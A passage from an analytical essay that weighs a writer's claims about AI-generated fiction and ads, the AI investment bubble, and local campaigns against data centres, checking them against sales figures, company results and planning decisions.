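The economist Martin Abel and the literary scholar Reed Johnson tested whether that prejudice affects what people will pay. They gave more than 650 people the first half of a story by ChatGPT and told some of them that a human had written it. Those who knew it was AI-made found it more predictable and less authentic than the others did, but were willing to give up just as much of their payment to read the ending.

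These were short texts, and a novel is much harder to sustain. Quality also depends on how people use the model. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages of up to 450 words in which trained writers and chatbots imitated award-winning authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human versions when the chatbots were given ordinary prompts. After the researchers trained a model further on each author's complete works, at a median cost of $81, the experts preferred the AI versions.

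### What sold and what failed

The South African romance writer Coral Hart is the clearest counterexample to the slogan. According to The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026), she writes the concept, characters and outline of each book, drafts it with AI and has a human proofreader look for errors and "AI tells". She says she has sold more than a million copies and earned over $1 million. *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that she uses more than ten pen names to hide her identity, so many of her readers probably don't know how she works. Her sales therefore show that readers will buy AI-drafted fiction, but not that they would do so knowingly.

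Literary publishing has punished AI work more often, usually after an accusation. Kill Your Darlings' *Writing in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* mentions that Hachette pulled the novel *Shy Girl* amid one such controversy, and that people questioned the originality of a regional winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Prospect's *Tell Me Why... AI has killed the author* suggests that AI has written a prize-winning story, which would mean that the judges liked it. Publishing AI work openly can also cause a dispute. The journal Daedalus knowingly published an AI-generated story in its autumn 2026 issue. *GenAI is like a magnet for poor decision-making* (Camestros Felapton, 2026) relays a complaint from the magazine Clarkesworld that Daedalus had also generated a biography for the supposed author, which drew Clarkesworld and two other magazines into the affair.

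McDonald's withdrew an AI-made Christmas advert in the Netherlands in December 2025 after viewers mocked it. The Nation (2025) describes the advert's twitchy characters and meaningless background figures. Indy Film Library (2025) complains that Coca-Cola made another AI advert in 2025 despite a similar backlash in 2024. The company had some reason to continue. The research firm System1 tested the 2024 advert on ordinary viewers and gave it its top score, so the people who objected online may not have been typical.

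Cheap AI videos attract viewers even when they look badly made. Victoria University of Wellington's *Spectacle, weirdness, and novelty* (2025) compares clips of animated kittens with the earliest films, such as Thomas Edison's *Boxing Cats* of 1894, which relied on spectacle and novelty before cinema turned to stories. If the comparison is right, audiences may tire of the kittens. But Morrison's view of culture suggests they will put up with a lot. He complained to Gieben that films, books and music are stuck in sequels and remakes, and studios keep making sequels because people buy tickets. The A.V. Club's *Outsmarting AI slop with a desire for the absurd and original* cites the failures of *Supergirl* and *Masters of the Universe* as signs of a revolt. But neither film was AI slop, so their failures don't show whether a desire for originality will turn audiences against it.

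### Can work that flops still cost artists their jobs?

Morrison says that AI-made art will flop and that AI is taking artists' work. Both can be true, because the person who hires an artist is often not the audience. For example, if a bank replaces its leaflet illustrator with AI, customers may dislike the drawings but keep their accounts, so the bank loses no business.

Novelists depend more directly on readers, but a book that takes little time or money to produce needs fewer sales to succeed. By Hart's own figures, her books sell about 2,700 copies each on average and earn about $2,700. A novelist who spent a year on a book with those sales could not live on it, but Hart publishes a book roughly every two days.

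## The investment bubble and the effort to stop AI

Morrison doubts that AI companies will earn back what they spend, though AI can take work from people even if they don't. He told Gieben in March 2025 that the fastest-growing speculative economy in the world was "being led by science fiction", by followers who believe in it and investors who are "duped by it". In his February 2026 essay he called the boom a "financial scam". No X posts by him about the bubble or its press coverage have turned up.

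Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, makes a scholarly version of the same argument, using statements and documents from the people promoting AGI. He argues that inflated promises of a transformed civilisation drew unprecedented investment to something with no clear definition. These sources show what the promoters promised, but they don't establish why investors put money in.

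"Duped" implies that the investors don't know what they are buying. But they kept investing after Altman told reporters in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. A person can think a share is overpriced and still buy it, hoping to sell before the price falls.

### Overpriced, unprofitable or useless

*Is the AI industry in a bubble?* defines a bubble as a period when prices greatly exceed the value that long-term fundamentals justify. By this definition, calling AI a bubble is a claim only about prices. Morrison conflates it with the claims that AI companies cannot earn an adequate return and that the technology "doesn't work the way the salesmen claim".

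The dot-com crash shows why claims about an investment bubble should be separated from claims about the technology. Bernoff (2025), in *Post-bubble AI; mobile authoring; Epstein cries Wolff*, recalls that venture capital funding fell by 80% and half a million technology workers lost their jobs. Yet the internet went on to change nearly everything people do. Cisco, which sold much of the equipment the internet ran on, was profitable in most of the following years, but its shares took until December 2025 to regain their March 2000 price. Anyone who bought them at the peak paid too much, even if they were right about the internet. The online pet shop Pets.com closed in 2000 because it sold goods for less than it paid for them, though its website worked and millions of people now buy pet food online.

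Some critics of the industry say AI is in a bubble without ruling out lasting effects. The left-wing economist Grace Blakeley, for example, writes in *Data centres and democracy* that AI is "absolutely in a bubble" but may still permanently change how the economy works.

Morrison connects the three claims with a further premise, "It's AGI or nothing". He thinks better chatbots could never justify so much investment, so the investment depends on reaching AGI, which he thinks large language models cannot do. This is a fair worry about the highest valuations, but a company can sell a great deal of software that falls short of AGI, as the 2026 accounts show.

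### The companies' results in 2026

In *Maybe there is no AI bubble* (March 2026), Kayser-Bril wrote of AI companies' "utter incapacity to generate profits". Anthropic made an operating profit the next quarter, then returned to a loss in the third. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that the company's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and that its operating loss was $567 million, or about 3% of revenue. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

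Anthropic's spending commitments are a better reason for doubt. They total about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Revenue therefore has to keep growing fast, but its quarterly growth had just slowed from about 144% to 47%. The claim that Anthropic "cannot become profitable" is too strong, since the company is close to breaking even, but it could still fail if demand levels off.

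Nvidia had quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). Morrison wrote in February that the boom had raised AI companies to "1000 times their actual value", and he named Nvidia as worth more than the annual output of any country except the United States and China. That meant a valuation of over $4 trillion. If Nvidia's actual value were a thousandth of that, it would be a little over $4 billion, which is less than the roughly $5 billion the company now earns in a week.

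Nvidia's profits depend on what its customers spend, and some of them spend borrowed money. Blakeley describes a circular network of financing in which Nvidia and Oracle fund OpenAI despite its losses because their own profits depend on its success. When a chipmaker invests in a company that then buys its chips, it is partly paying for its own sales.

The Bank of England shares this concern. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, November 2026). The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures after recent falls.

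One such measure is the Shiller price-earnings ratio, which divides share prices by companies' average inflation-adjusted earnings over ten years. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* points out that the American market fell 20% to 33% after each of three recent periods when the ratio was above 30. But the ratio is a poor guide to timing. The first of those periods began in September 2017, and an investor who sold then and stayed out would have missed the market more than doubling by late 2025.

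Morrison has good support for the claim that AI shares may be overpriced and his fear that a crash would hurt banks and pension funds. He goes too far when he adds that it would "bankrupt governments like our own". The public investment he cites is just over £2 billion, while the British government spends more than £1.3 trillion a year. A crash would cost the Treasury much more than £2 billion in lost taxes, but the 2008 crash did too, and Britain did not go bankrupt.

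### His earlier bubble

Morrison has predicted a technology crash before. In January 2012 he wrote a Guardian article about self-published e-books. The Wheeler Centre's *Will DIY e-Publishing Kill the Book?* summarises it as a warning of the damage to writers and publishers when the "self-e-publishing bubble" burst. Morrison matched the boom to economist Hyman Minsky's seven stages of a bubble, from an initial disturbance through euphoria to a crash. He also joked that he had earned more from writing about the end of books than from publishing them.

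In *Is There a Self-Publishing Bubble?*, Bransford (2012) wrote that, after a decade of bubbles, he could see why people had been discussing the idea of a self-publishing bubble since the Guardian piece. A commentary posted by ayjay (2012) partly agreed, arguing that e-books were "here to stay" but that the hope that an unknown writer could engineer a bestseller overnight with social media was a delusion.

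That was the better forecast. The bibliographic company Bowker counted roughly 235,000 self-published titles in the United States in 2011 and more than 2.6 million in 2023, not including the many Kindle books without an ISBN. The crash never came, although most self-published writers earn little, as Morrison expected.

The mistake about e-books is weaker evidence about AI than it might seem. Minsky's theory describes booms in which people borrow to buy assets and have to sell when prices stop rising, which pushes prices down further. A self-published novelist mostly risks her own time, not borrowed money. The AI boom involves far more borrowing, so it fits the theory much better than e-books did.

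### Newspapers with AI deals

Morrison thinks the press has helped inflate the bubble. In the February essay he says that many newspapers' deals with companies such as OpenAI give them "contractual 'incentives'" to favour AI, and that readers get "endless pro-AI propaganda" as a result.

News organizations do have deals with AI companies. *Anti-scale* lists the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer among OpenAI's partners. But Morrison offers no evidence that the deals changed what journalists wrote. Showing that would require comparing coverage before and after a deal, or between papers with and without one. Two examples involving Morrison are evidence against such an effect. The Guardian's owner signed with OpenAI in February 2025, and four months later the paper published his story about ChatGPT inventing three novels by him. TIME also has a deal with OpenAI, and he praises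 its cover story on the backlash against AI.

TIME's record is mixed, though. Common Dreams' *Who Will Side With the People Over the 'Architects of AI'?* criticizes the magazine for naming the "Architects of AI" its 2025 Person of the Year, only about two months before the backlash cover. Editors like a strong story in either direction, and that may explain more of TIME's coverage than the contracts do.

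Morrison makes a stronger case when he complains about reporters who repeat company predictions. He calls Anthropic's statement that it doesn't know whether its models are conscious "the Carlsberg Trick", after the lager advertised as "probably" the best in the world. He says this hint of consciousness "managed to raise them $30 billion", but he doesn't show that it persuaded any investor. Anthropic's fast-growing sales are a much more likely reason for the investment.

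### From a crash to "fifty victories"

In early 2025 Morrison told Welsh what a decelerationist could do. People could campaign for copyright enforcement, environmental limits on data centres and compensation for anyone harmed by AI. They could also discourage investment, "burst the AI bubble" and push for a crash in the AI economy, which "might hold AI back for a few years". He was not confident that this would work. He said countries afraid of missing out would compete to deregulate, so campaigners might only be building "small walls and dams" against a tsunami.

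A year later he had a more definite plan and much more hope. He argues in the February essay that investors' faith in AGI depends on ever larger models. These need more data centres, and the companies have about two years to build them before investors lose patience. Planning decisions are slow and local, so residents who turn up to council meetings "armed with facts" can use up that time. He thinks fifty such victories might be enough. He no longer wants a sudden crash, which would also bring down banks and pension funds, and hopes that steady refusals will deflate the bubble slowly.

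The essay doesn't return to the international race that worried Morrison in 2025. If American and British councils refuse data centres, companies can build in countries that want them.

Morrison bases his belief that bigger models cannot reach AGI partly on expert opinion. He cites a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. He also cites OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever on the shrinking gains from larger pre-training, the stage in which models learn to predict text. Neither the survey nor Sutskever's view implies that progress will stop. Developers had already moved much of their effort to later stages of training, and the theorems of autumn 2026 came after the survey.

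Morrison's history is less reliable. He describes two "AI winters", from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 2000, when funders gave up on the field. The slumps were real, but he blames the first on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Expert systems boomed in the 1980s, and their failure helped to cause the second slump. He blames the second on support vector machines, a statistical method that only became popular in the 1990s and worked well. More importantly, the earlier researchers depended heavily on governments and had few customers, so they had little other income when the grants stopped.

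The mechanism is also flawed because refusing data centres keeps computing power scarce, which protects companies that already own some and spares investors from overbuilding. Telecoms companies went bankrupt after the dot-com boom partly because they had laid far more cable than anyone needed. Scarcity does hurt companies that rent computing power. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

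### Edinburgh, New Brunswick and TIME

Morrison opens the essay with three pieces of news, the first being Edinburgh's refusal of a 213-megawatt data centre on a former Royal Bank of Scotland site. He reports the vote correctly. Wilson (2026), in *Edinburgh Council refuses planning permission for AI data centre*, confirms that councillors rejected the proposal unanimously on 4 February, against their planning officers' advice. Morrison also quotes a witness who said "the Americans didn't know what hit them", but the applicant was Shelborn Drummond, a company belonging to the site's landowner, not an American technology firm.

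The council refused because it did not accept that the project was a "green data centre" under national planning policy, according to New Project Media's *Edinburgh Council rejects planning app for 213 MW Shelborn Drummond green site*. That reason may be open to challenge, since the Scottish Government had not yet defined what "green" requires. The developer appealed on 31 March. The official case record, DPEA's *PPA-230-2794 (Planning Permission Appeal)* (2026), shows that ministers took over the decision on 17 August. They had announced no result by mid-November, so the refusal Morrison had celebrated nine months earlier could still be overturned.

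The second event was in New Brunswick, New Jersey, where the city council voted unanimously to remove data centres from a redevelopment plan and restore a park. In *New Brunswick rejects data center plan following public backlash*, Knapp (2026) dates the vote to 18 February, a day earlier than Morrison does. She also gives 27,000 square feet as the size of the building, which Morrison mistook for the size of the site. City officials said the proposal was not final.

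The building's size matters for a strategy that counts victories. Fifty wins the size of New Brunswick's would involve less floor space than the one in Edinburgh, where the two buildings could have had up to 1.4 million square feet in total.

The third event was TIME's cover story, *The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026). It describes nearly 200 activists from both main parties gathering in Virginia, which fits Morrison's picture of a strange coalition. He repeats the magazine's figure of $98 billion in stalled projects and credits it to an "activist website". But Data Center Watch belongs to a consulting firm that advises clients on the political risks to data centres, which gives the firm a reason to make those risks look large. The estimate also combines "blocked or delayed" projects, and a delayed data centre may still open.

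### More refusals and more chips

Opposition grew quickly after the essay. Data Center Watch counted at least 75 American projects, worth more than $130 billion, that were delayed or cancelled in the first three months of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833. On 3 November, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) describes an almost complete defeat for the industry, which won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

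Scottish campaigners have also made progress. From August, councils had to tell ministers about any proposed data centre above 50 megawatts. In *Progress on Data Centres in Scotland, but more work remains*, the Labour MP Scott Arthur (2026) explains that in September the government promised national guidance by the end of the year and required environmental assessments for all such projects. In *Celebrating a big win and planning what comes next*, Jones (2026) welcomed a parliamentary vote to pause decisions until the guidance was ready. But Stop Climate Chaos Scotland (2026) warned the planning minister in a letter, *New developments regarding hyperscale data centres*, that the pause seemed to depend on voluntary agreements between developers and councils.

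Modern Scot's *6,000 March Against AI Data Centres as Scotland Still Lacks a Definition* (2026) reports that about 6,000 people, by the organisers' estimate, marched in Edinburgh on 14 November. The marchers wanted consultation and a halt to decisions in the meantime, a more modest demand than Morrison's. Many people who dislike a data centre's effect on their electricity bills do not want to bring down the AI industry.

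So far the industry has kept growing. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023, but the slowdown began well before the big protests. If delays count as victories, opponents may therefore have already won Morrison's fifty without stopping the boom. However, his two years run until early 2028, and the effect of this year's refusals may not show up until later because chips sold in 2026 can go into buildings that councils approved long before.

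### Can anyone stop it?

In their 2025 conversation, Morrison asked Gieben whether control by algorithms was inevitable or whether people could still reverse it. Gieben replied that progress is "very asymmetrical", since surveillance technology doesn't reach many parts of the world. He thought a larger danger was a split between a technologically enhanced elite and everyone else. He also cited the philosopher John Gray, who regards steady progress as an illusion that disappears over a few lifetimes. Gieben hoped that ordinary people would grow more of their food, rely less on the system and leave the elite to become irrelevant.

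This supports Morrison's view that nothing about AI is inevitable, but it leads Gieben's gardeners to resist by withdrawing from the machine, rather than by trying to stop it for everyone as Morrison's campaigners do.

The only published objections found to Morrison's strategy are in the comments under his essay. The reader who had shown the essay to people working in AI also relayed their opinion that nobody can stop the technology and that a country that doesn't use it faces a terrible economic future. Another reader replied that this was hard to reconcile with democracy.

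The history of genetically modified crops suggests that both readers are partly right. Public opposition has kept the crops off nearly all of Europe's fields for 25 years, so voters can refuse a technology. But American and Brazilian farmers grew them anyway, and Europe imports their soya as animal feed. Similarly, a town that rejects a data centre can still use chatbots that run elsewhere.
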